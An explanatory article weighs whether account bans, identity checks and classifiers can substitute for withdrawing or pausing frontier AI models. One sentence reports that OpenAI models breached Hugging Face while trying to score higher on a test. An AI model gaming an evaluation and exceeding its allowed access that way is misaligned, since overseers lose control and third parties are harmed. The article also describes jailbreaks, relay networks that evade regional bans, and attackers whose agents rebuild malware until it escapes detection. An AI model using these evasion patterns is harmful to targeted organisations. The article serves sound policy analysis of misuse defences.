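# Whether account bans, know-your-customer rules and classifiers can substitute for halting after AI misuse

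## Account bans, identity checks, classifiers and the kinds of halt

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, mostly run these models on servers they control. Customers send requests through an app or an API, which lets other software call the model. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can decide which customers and which requests to answer.

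Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI model to cause or prepare harm, for instance by writing malware or running a scam. It does not include harm from models acting without a person's direction. Developers respond to misuse with access controls, which determine who may use a hosted model and for what. An account ban cuts off an account, or a linked group of accounts, after the developer has found misuse. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking, require verifying who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer will do, before or while serving them. A classifier is a separate model or detector that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous.

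A halt, the more drastic remedy, means withdrawing a released frontier model, holding back a release, or pausing the training of stronger models. The dispute is over whether access controls contain misuse well enough that misuse gives no reason to halt.

### The path of a malicious request

Someone who wants a hosted model's help in breaking into a company's network first needs an account. When they sign up, the provider has little to go on beyond what they hand over, such as payment details and an apparent location. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids stolen payment methods, automated sign-ups and new accounts opened to get round a ban, and the company runs defences against fraudulent account creation. Document checks are the exception. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may face one when trying to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks,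 and must then show a physical government photo ID and perhaps take a live selfie. OpenAI asks for such proof only "occasionally", according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Passing a check confirms a user's identity but doesn't show what they intend to do.

The provider sees even less when the person comes in through another company's product. The account belongs to the business that built the product, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* leaves it to that business whether to pass on an ID for each user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. Without the code, OpenAI has trouble telling one user of an app from another and may have to block the whole organisation to stop one person. Resellers, intermediaries that are often unauthorised, make this worse by passing many customers' requests to a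 model through their own accounts.

The model itself may refuse a request. Developers train their models to decline plainly harmful requests, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists malicious code and fraudulent content among the things Claude learns to recognise. But the model can judge only from the conversation, and the person can lie. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests.

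Classifiers run alongside the model. When an Anthropic classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. OpenAI can delay an answer on its API while it runs further checks, and it withholds the answer if the request fails them. Of the safeguards in this chain, only refusal and classifiers can act on a request before the user receives anything usable.

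Classifiers struggle because much dangerous work looks like honest work. Security professionals also break into systems, with the owner's permission, but the wording of a request seldom proves that they have it. In July 2026, Anthropic described the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it had released the month before. They sort cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. Anthropic chose to block exploit development and penetration testing for now, although both are routine in security work. It also set a wide "safety margin", so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This leads to more false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model or abilities that the public cannot use, are meant to reduce these refusals.

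An attacker can also split a job into pieces that each look innocent. To catch this, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together for harm that shows only in the aggregate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argued that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can run over many sessions and accounts. Starting with Fable 5, the company therefore kept customers' data for 30 days. The stored data also helps it notice intruders who use a corporate customer's stolen credentials and otherwise look like that customer.

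Banks and other regulated firms found the data retention hard to accept. Anthropic responded with a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, automatically scans a rolling window of traffic, and sends any alarm to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Until the system was ready, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. By Anthropic's own argument, this made their traffic harder to police in the meantime.

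After an automated system flags an exchange, the company investigates. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes how trained reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. OpenAI notifies the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to others. A separate team at Anthropic handles the most serious cases, and it also uses outside data and monitors hacker forums. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the team detects and investigates misuse, attributes it to a known actor where the evidence allows, and only then bans the account.

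The speed of a ban varies. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once its reviewers have found a bannable offence, and may also ban the user's other accounts. It acts more slowly against organisations on its API, under a procedure that it introduced with GPT-5 and now aims at suspicious biological and chemical activity. Repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email, and if they continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI can block a single end user sooner, but it warns that the block works only if the organisation stops that person from opening a new account.

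Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the later period and won 42,000 of them, roughly one in ten. The ban totals are a poor guide to malicious use because they cover every breach of the company's terms, such as use by minors or from unsupported countries, and omit anyone Anthropic didn't detect.

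When one company bans a user, the user's accounts at other companies stay open. To narrow that gap, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a voluntary agreement under which its member firms exchange jailbreaks, information about potential attackers and technical indicators of their activity. When the Forum published its *Progress Update*, only members were taking part, but a trial for other developers was planned. Developers publish some of this information in threat-intelligence reports, where they describe malicious users they have found and how they responded.

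### Four kinds of halt

Withdrawing a model takes away something that people already use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls. Withdrawal works only on hosted models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because people can download its parameters and run it without the developer's servers, accounts or filters.

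Holding a release keeps a finished model from the public until its safeguards are good enough. In its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI may also hold a release only partially, by limiting who can use the model or turning off certain features, and a partial hold is hard to tell apart from access controls.

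Developers already use safeguards as a substitute for withholding a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and refined it afterwards, rather than holding the model back until it had a precise one. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic argues that waiting would have delayed the model's benefits. OpenAI did something similar at a higher level of danger when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with strengthened protections, which it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level of the company's framework.

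A pause in training by one developer affects models that are still unfinished. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was responding mainly to its own models' behavior and capabilities rather than to misuse by customers. Its models had breached the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a test, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be critically capable at hacking.

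A general pause would bind all frontier developers, or all those within a country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing", a milder idea, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. No mechanism for this exists yet. In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter to ask the US government to support an international effort to build one. The case for stopping together is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Fudan University has summarised one proposal in which laboratories in several countries would suspend work at the same time, subject to verification.

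Withdrawing a model or holding one back limits public access to a particular system, as bans and classifiers do, so a developer can weigh these measures directly against each other. A training pause leaves every released model in use, so it would not hinder a fraud ring that already writes its messages with one. Access controls, however, do not stop capabilities from growing, and safeguards that worked for one model have to work again for a stronger one, where a single failure may help an attacker more. A pause could give society time to prepare for misuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on pacing development so that society could "harden" around new capabilities.

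### One guarded model, or every model in reach

"Do access controls work?" runs together two questions that can have different answers:

1. Do the controls contain misuse of the model they guard?
2. Do they contain misuse across all the models an attacker can reach?

A developer could block every misuser it detects and still do little to reduce misuse overall, because those people can go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in one operation. Someone OpenAI bans can try a rival's hosted model, buy access from a reseller or download an open-weight model. How much capability they lose by switching to an open-weight model depends on the capability lag, the time between the best closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger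 one, can shorten the lag by transferring some of the abilities of a model with safeguards to one without them.

The useful measure is uplift, meaning how much more harm, or progress towards it, a person achieves with AI than without it. To judge one model's safeguards, we have to compare the model with whatever else the person could have used. Anthropic includes this comparison in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks and gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

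A withdrawal or pause by one developer also leaves other developers' models available, and even a general pause would not remove open-weight models from computers where they are already stored.

### How much containment each harm requires

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, of which fraud, influence operations, surveillance, cyberattack and biological weapons matter most here. How well account bans, identity checks and classifiers must work to substitute for a halt differs for each, mainly because of how much damage one missed case can do and whether the provider can still act in time.

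Fraud causes harm through many separate losses. Anthropic's cases include a network of fake dating apps, and banning such a network after it has defrauded its first victims still protects the people it would have defrauded next. A safeguard that misses some fraudsters can therefore be worth having, and even adequate, if it keeps total losses down.

Influence operations, covert attempts to sway public opinion, leave even more room for a late response, because they need an audience and usually time to build one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that when the company banned a group of Russian accounts promoting a fake think tank, the campaign was already running but appeared to have reached only small audiences. Stopping an operation at that stage is arguably good enough.

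A late ban does less against surveillance. Anthropic found people using Claude to work on systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Such software may keep running after its builder loses the account, and it can gravely harm the people it tracks, even if these cases are few.

Cyberattacks range from a petty criminal's clumsy intrusion, which resembles fraud in scale, to an attack on a hospital or a power grid, which could do lasting damage within hours, faster than a review that begins with a warning email. The tolerable failure rate falls as models improve. Astra's rating means that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

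Controls on AI misuse have the least margin for error when the threat is biological weapons. Stopping 99 of 100 dangerous users would be an excellent result against fraud, but the hundredth user with a working pathogen could cause more deaths than the other 99 would have caused by any other means. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it is unacceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how strong safeguards must be. The company blocks suspect answers immediately and leaves review and suspension for afterwards. A ban can't take back instructions that a person has already read, but slower measures still have some value because a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, and an investigation may catch up before they have both.

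## The conditions under which access controls would be enough

Every restriction on an AI capability also stops some people who mean no harm, so even an effective restriction may not be worth having. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) explains when one is worthwhile. It divides the path from misuse to damage into three stages, called the Misuse Chain. Society can limit the capabilities an attacker needs, reduce the harm once an attack is under way, or respond afterwards, for example by prosecuting the attacker. Bans, identity checks and classifiers all act at the first stage, as does a halt.

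Measures at the first stage tend to be blunt because the developer has to act before anything has happened, when it knows little about what a user will do with an answer. Anderljung and Hazell note that law enforcement mostly finds and punishes crimes rather than pre-empting them, with exceptions such as the international controls on chemical weapons and their ingredients.

### Blocked misuse against blocked use

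To weigh a restriction, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. Above 1, the restriction is worth having.

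As a hypothetical example, suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious request does on average 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is then 0.1, so the unguarded model does ten times as much good as harm. A classifier that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary ones has a targetedness ratio of 90. The product of the two ratios is 9, which means the harm the classifier prevents is nine times the good it blocks.

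Withdrawing the model would stop all misuse and all legitimate use, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.1. If the classifier is already running, withdrawal looks even worse, because it prevents only the remaining tenth of the harm and gives up the remaining 99% of the benefit. Withdrawal then becomes worthwhile only when a malicious request does more than about 99,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. If an ordinary request saves someone ten minutes, that threshold is less than two years of one person's time, which a small chance of mass death per malicious request would exceed.

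A temporary hold reduces both sides of this sum equally. It is better than running the classifier only if the developer uses the time to improve the safeguards or others use it to prepare.

Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting capabilities is warranted when measures at the later stages are not enough, the potential harm is high, and a targeted restriction exists. They apply this to a 2021 case in which two researchers got a drug-discovery model to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours. Restriction looks justified there because defending the public against a chemical attack is hard, and an approval process could still let legitimate researchers see such results. The case for restriction is much weaker for spear phishing (scam messages tailored to one victim), because the messages can look just like honest marketing and better screening of incoming mail may do more than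 any filter on the model.

### Leakage and retries

Access controls come in layers, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of these stops every infection, but together they prevent many. The hope that layers will be enough rests on a calculation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of the chances that it passes each one.

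In an example that again uses invented figures, identity checks stop 60% of 1,000 malicious attempts, leaving 400. Classifiers stop 90% of those, leaving 40. Monitoring catches half of the remaining attempts in time, so 20 succeed. The leakage, the share of attempts that get through, is 2%.

An attacker can usually try more than once. If a system blocks 98% of attempts, one person who makes 50 independent attempts has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of failing every time, and so about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

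The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example (invented figures) | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change; layers fail independently | 2% | 50 | 64% |
| Monitoring misses 80%, not 50%, of what classifiers miss | 3.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Whatever passes the classifiers passes the other layers too | 10% | 50 | 99.5% |
| Attacker passes the identity check once and keeps the account | 5% | 50 | 92% |
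| Each attempt costs ten times as much | 2% | 5 | 10% |

The same trick can defeat several layers at once. A request worded to look innocent, for example, may fool both the classifier and the person who reviews the log. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that techniques that each fail one time in 100 can together fail as rarely as once in ten billion, but only if their failures are unrelated. In practice they seem to be related. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks in which every measurable pair of layers tended to fail on the same attacks.

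Identity checks also break the assumption that attempts are independent, because the same person passes or fails every time. Suppose 600 people in 1,000 can never pass, however often they try, and 400 always can. Each of the 400 faces only the classifiers and the monitoring, and about 370 of them get through within 50 attempts. That is fewer than the 640 the simple sum predicts, but those who succeed are good at getting past identity checks and may be skilled in other ways too.

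Bans help mainly by making each retry take longer. Suppose an attacker has 100 hours and 2% of attempts get past the filters (the leakage rate). At two hours per attempt, the attacker can try 50 times and has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure leads to a ban, and replacing the account raises the time per attempt to 20 hours, the attacker can try only five times and the chance of success falls to about 10%. Better filters alone would have to cut leakage from 2% to 0.2% to achieve the same reduction. The average time needed for a success is the time per attempt divided by the leakage rate, so bans raise it from 100 hours to 1,000. An attacker who expects a success to be worth less than 1,000 hours of work has no reason to start.

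Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, derive a condition of this kind formally. In their model a defender and an attacker race to find a hole in an AI system. The attacker gives up when

m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds and closes holes first, μ is the rate at which it repairs a successful break-in, v is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside, r is how fast the attacker's effort turns up holes, and c is what that effort costs. Doubling the cost of searching halves the combined speed that the defender needs. But v is a rate of income. That suits a fraudster who needs weeks of access, and it doesn't suit someone who needs one answer once, because shutting them out afterwards takes nothing away from them.

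According to the same paper, a record of prompt repairs is not evidence that the risk today is low. The developer eventually closes any given hole if testers keep finding holes, repairs work and updates don't undo them. But if new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, at least one hole may be open at every moment.

### When a blocked user goes elsewhere

The example so far assumes that attackers can try only one model. Suppose instead that half of the 980 blocked attackers switch to an equally capable model with no safeguards and succeed there. Then 510 of the 1,000 attackers get the help they wanted, although the developer still records 98% as blocked.

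How realistic this is depends on what else a blocked user could turn to. The safety organisation FAR.AI tested leading hosted models and found that the cost of breaking their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), so a blocked user can look for a model with weaker safeguards. They could also move to an open-weight model, but the largest ones take substantial computing power and expertise to run (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), which would hold back an amateur more than a well-funded group.

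*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond the available alternatives. If an equally good unguarded model exists, a leak from the guarded one adds little harm, so blocking the leak prevents little harm.

### Why 98% can be plenty or far too little

An example with invented figures shows how much fraud differs from biological weapons. If 1,000 fraud attempts would each take $5,000 from a victim, blocking 98% of them cuts the losses from $5 million to $100,000. Retries raise the total again, but gradually, and the developer can tighten its controls as losses grow.

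Now suppose that 100 people want help with a pathogen that could kill a million, and that one in 100 of those who get help carries out the attack. Without controls, the expected toll is a million deaths. If controls block 98% of them, two people get help, the chance of an attack is about 2%, and the expected toll is 20,000 deaths. The controls remove the same share of the harm as in the fraud case, but the remaining harm is still intolerable. If each person can try 50 times, about 64 get help and the chance of at least one attack rises to 47%. Losses would not build up gradually and give warning, because the first sign that too many people were getting through may be the attack itself.

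### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A developer that wants to release a dangerous model behind access controls needs to argue that the controls are strong enough. Engineers in fields such as aviation and defence call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer shows that although the model can do it, the developer's measures keep the ability from people who would misuse it.

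*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a control case for a hypothetical developer. The developer first sets a threshold for the expected large-scale harm from its model. It then has to defend three claims. The first is that the model adds to the risk only by helping novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, along one identified pathway. The second is that, with the safeguards in place, the risk on that pathway stays under the threshold. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

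Most of the work goes into the second claim, and it runs as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice on that pathway would ask.
2. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get as many of these requests answered as it can. For each member the developer plots requests answered against hours spent.
3. The developer tests bans separately, since constant bans would interrupt the search. In the main test nobody loses an account. Members learn when they would have lost it, and the developer adds the time that a replacement would have cost them. A second red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use.
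4. An uplift model turns the hours into expected harm.

In the uplift model, yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage of a success, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant deployed and the risk with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards affect the calculation only through the time it takes to evade them. In an invented example, an unguarded assistant would give a novice a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches 10% only after 90 days, and many would have given up by then.

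Testing continues after release because the public will find jailbreaks that the red team missed. The developer promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that defeats the safeguards overnight. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time even with full help.

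The safety case includes a halt, because the developer restricts access to the model if it can't repair the safeguards within the month. On this argument, access controls can substitute for withholding a model today because the developer is able and committed to restrict it later. A company that would never withdraw a profitable model can't honestly make this argument, and no developer can make it for a model with open weights.

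Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary. They leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days, and say that a safety case is hard to make when a handful of requests is enough to cause harm. The calculation also focuses on novices and leaves out skilled, well-funded groups, so the developer has to show by other means that its model gives such groups little help.

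### Controls as a way to gain time

Even a sound safety case goes out of date as the ability it covers gets cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a "performance effect", in which the same money buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders tend to reach new abilities first and others follow.

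In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that using access controls to hold back a dangerous ability indefinitely would require increasingly invasive and decreasingly effective surveillance. A government concerned with whichever models are most advanced can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But misuse depends on a fixed ability, such as enabling a novice to attack a power grid, and the number of people who can build a model with that ability keeps growing. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on this point. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

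After the first model gains an ability, it takes time for that ability to spread. Toner proposes treating this time as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what is coming and can prepare. Preparing for biological threats might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum vaccines. On this view, limited restrictions are worthwhile because they lengthen the buffer.

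Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort the preparations by where they interrupt the harm. Against phishing, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents so that stolen ones are less useful (remedy). They describe a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, then implementing them and measuring the results. They also recommend that companies release models in stages, to give society time to go through this cycle.

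Whether the time is enough depends on a race. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which only selected defenders have a new model. The period helps only if they deploy their protections before attackers obtain a substitute and before general release. With defenders deploying at rate μ, attackers finding substitutes at rate λ, and a period of length τ, the chance of that is

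μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

A longer head start does little unless defenders are quick. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely help because attackers would still usually win. If defenders take about five months and attackers just over a year, values that Commey uses for illustration, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time.

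The adaptation argument can fail outright. Toner concedes that society may not keep up if several new threats arrive within a few years. Attack may also be inherently easier than defence in some fields. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In such fields, more time helps less, and preventing the spread of the ability to attack matters more.

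### Five conditions, and whether a halt would do better

Access controls would remove misuse as a reason for halting if five conditions held. For each condition, a halt has to improve on access controls.

1. *Leakage is low, counted over all the attempts an attacker can make.* Withdrawing a model brings its leakage to zero, at the price of all its legitimate use. That is a good bargain only when the harm still getting through exceeds the benefit of everything else people do with the model. A training pause helps only with the leakage of models still to come.

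2. *Retries are expensive.* A developer whose banned users return within minutes can fix this with stricter identity checks, which cost honest users less than losing the model would. Holding a release until the checks work makes sense if the ability is dangerous enough. An open-ended halt would be hard to justify on this ground alone.

3. *The developer detects misuse before the harm happens.* Once a model is public, withdrawal has no advantage in speed over a ban, because both wait for the same detection. Holding the model back beforehand does have one. The faster a harm follows from the first useful answer, the stronger the case for a hold, and this is exactly where the safety case above gives out.

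4. *No equally capable model without safeguards is within reach.* If there is one, a halt by a single developer stops misuse no better than its bans did. It may even do damage. Commey shows that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the ability, and these may be under-resourced defenders rather than sophisticated attackers. Amateurs often have no other route either, and in Commey's model keeping control of access comes out best when casual misuse is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes. A halt by all developers could keep the ability from appearing elsewhere, but Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few actors have it. It has to come early.

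5. *The worst case is tolerable.* When one success would be a catastrophe, a small leak is unacceptable however good the average, and a halt has its best claim. The claim still depends on the fourth condition, because halting a model protects nobody from an attacker who has an equivalent. It also depends on what people do with the time, since the halt will end or the ability will spread despite it. A year's pause in which governments build up vaccine production and DNA screening lowers the toll of a later attack. If they do nothing, the same attack comes a year later.

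## Case reports on banned users

Access controls can substitute for a halt only if developers catch misuse before it does harm and banned users find it hard to come back. Most of the public evidence on both points comes from threat-intelligence reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### How a case gets into a report

Investigations often begin with an alert from the company's own detection systems, but outsiders supply leads too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. A tip from OpenAI about banned users returning to ChatGPT led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign that posed as grassroots opinion. Investigators link related accounts, read the users' requests, look for the results on the open internet and ban the accounts. The company then decides which cases to publish.

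Anthropic states in its September 2026 report that its cases are the most notable and novel it found between December 2025 and August 2026, rather than typical misuse. They show what some attackers managed to do with Claude, but very little about how often this happens. The report covers a few dozen operations, while Anthropic bans millions of accounts in half a year for violations of all kinds.

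A company can only write up users it caught, so almost every published case ends in a ban, and detection appears never to fail. To know how well bans contain misuse, we would need to know how many people tried to misuse a model and what share of them got what they wanted before losing access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives those numbers in its case reports.

The nearest thing to a count comes from biology, where Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the same work could serve medicine or weapons. The figure excludes anyone whose institution Anthropic could not identify.

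The companies also see only part of each operation. Anthropic can watch someone write propaganda with Claude, but has to rely on outside research to learn who read it. OpenAI's figures for fraud come largely from the fraudsters. Judging by its messages, the Cambodian network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify any of the losses. Companies see even less after a ban, because they learn what the user did next only if the user returns and gets caught or somebody else reports on them. If a company hears nothing more, the ban may have worked, or the user may have moved somewhere the company cannot see.

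Each company has an interest in how these incidents are presented. Anthropic and OpenAI are describing how well their own safeguards worked. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces a new kind of threat together with a Gemini-based product for defending against it. These interests are a reason to give specific facts, such as the number of organisations breached, more weight than the headlines.

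Apart from a single distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it reports, and it points out that these models have stronger safeguards. This finding should be read with care because attackers had little opportunity to try either model. Fable 5 had been public only since June 2026 and was offline for several weeks of that time, and Mythos is not open to the public.

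### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) comes closer to a systematic sample. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched what each user did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, and gave each user a risk score. The sample includes only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. This probably tilts it towards heavier users, since someone who loses an account after two or three requests leaves little to analyse.

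AI helped 67.3% of the users (560 accounts) prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Far fewer, 6.5% (54 accounts), used it for the harder work of "lateral movement", which means getting from one compromised machine to others inside a victim's network. But between the first and second half of the year, the share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a breached system rose by 8.9%, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%.

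Anthropic calls this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but there are less alarming explanations. Anthropic may have become better at detecting serious attackers or at recording what they did. The share of higher-risk users can also rise without any increase in their number. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company bans 150 higher-risk and 300 lower-risk users in one half-year, then 150 and 118 in the next. The higher-risk share rises from 33% to 56% because amateurs have dropped out, perhaps deterred by better safeguards. The individual cases below point in the same direction as the trend, so AI making attackers more dangerous probably explains at least part of it, but the percentages alone can't show that.

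The finding on skill matters more for how bans work. The least skilled users in the sample employed about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques in an attack no longer reveals much about the attacker's skill. Knowing whether someone used a chat window, the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not help either. A better sign of danger was software that a user had built around the model so that it could carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. A reviewer deciding which flagged accounts to investigate first can no longer set aside the ones that look like beginners.

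### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese-backed group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies worldwide and steal information. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, the group succeeded in a few of the attempts. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each attempt.

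Anthropic later scored the campaign with the method it had used on the 832 accounts. The group had used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk users, but it received the maximum risk score of 100 because Anthropic found that the model had run commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stolen credentials and made tactical decisions largely by itself.

The ban came too late for the companies that the group had already breached. Most of the 30 targets escaped, but it is hard to know how much the ban helped, since the targets' own defences and the model's mistakes may have stopped many of the attempts.

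More is known about what later happened to the method than to the espionage group. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download free software that reproduces much of the tooling. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist, using stolen keys to access Claude, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Banning the group could not stop others from copying its method, and publishing the case may have helped the method spread, although defenders also learned what to expect.

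### GTG-20006

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators spied on Ukrainian and European governments, military intelligence bodies and drone manufacturers. They used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to sorting what they stole. Their own work was mostly refining the automated workflows when needed.

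In one of those workflows, GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products had detected its tools and, if so, rebuild them until the products no longer did. Once defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, its owner has to spend time and money replacing it. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, replace tools faster than defenders can learn to spot them.

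Before it lost its accounts, the group targeted more than 20 organisations, by Anthropic's count. It stole email from at least eight organisations, copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so we can't tell how long detection took, but the group had time to spend several days taking apart the stolen drone software.

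Anthropic says that in each of its cyber cases it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It does not report what GTG-20006 did after the ban. The group kept its stolen data and presumably most of its malware and servers, and a state intelligence service has strong reasons to continue, by hand or with another model. The ban probably slowed the group down, but the case is still a failure by the standard of containment.

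### Five biological cases

Anthropic also published five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, so the cases may not count as misuse in the sense of deliberate harm. They are still informative because the users evaded controls meant to keep Claude out of certain countries, and a weapons programme could do the same.

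In the first case, a user asked for help with a grant application in May 2026, and a classifier blocked every exchange about it. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the research was planned for a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions the company does not serve. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic, and informed other AI laboratories and government authorities.

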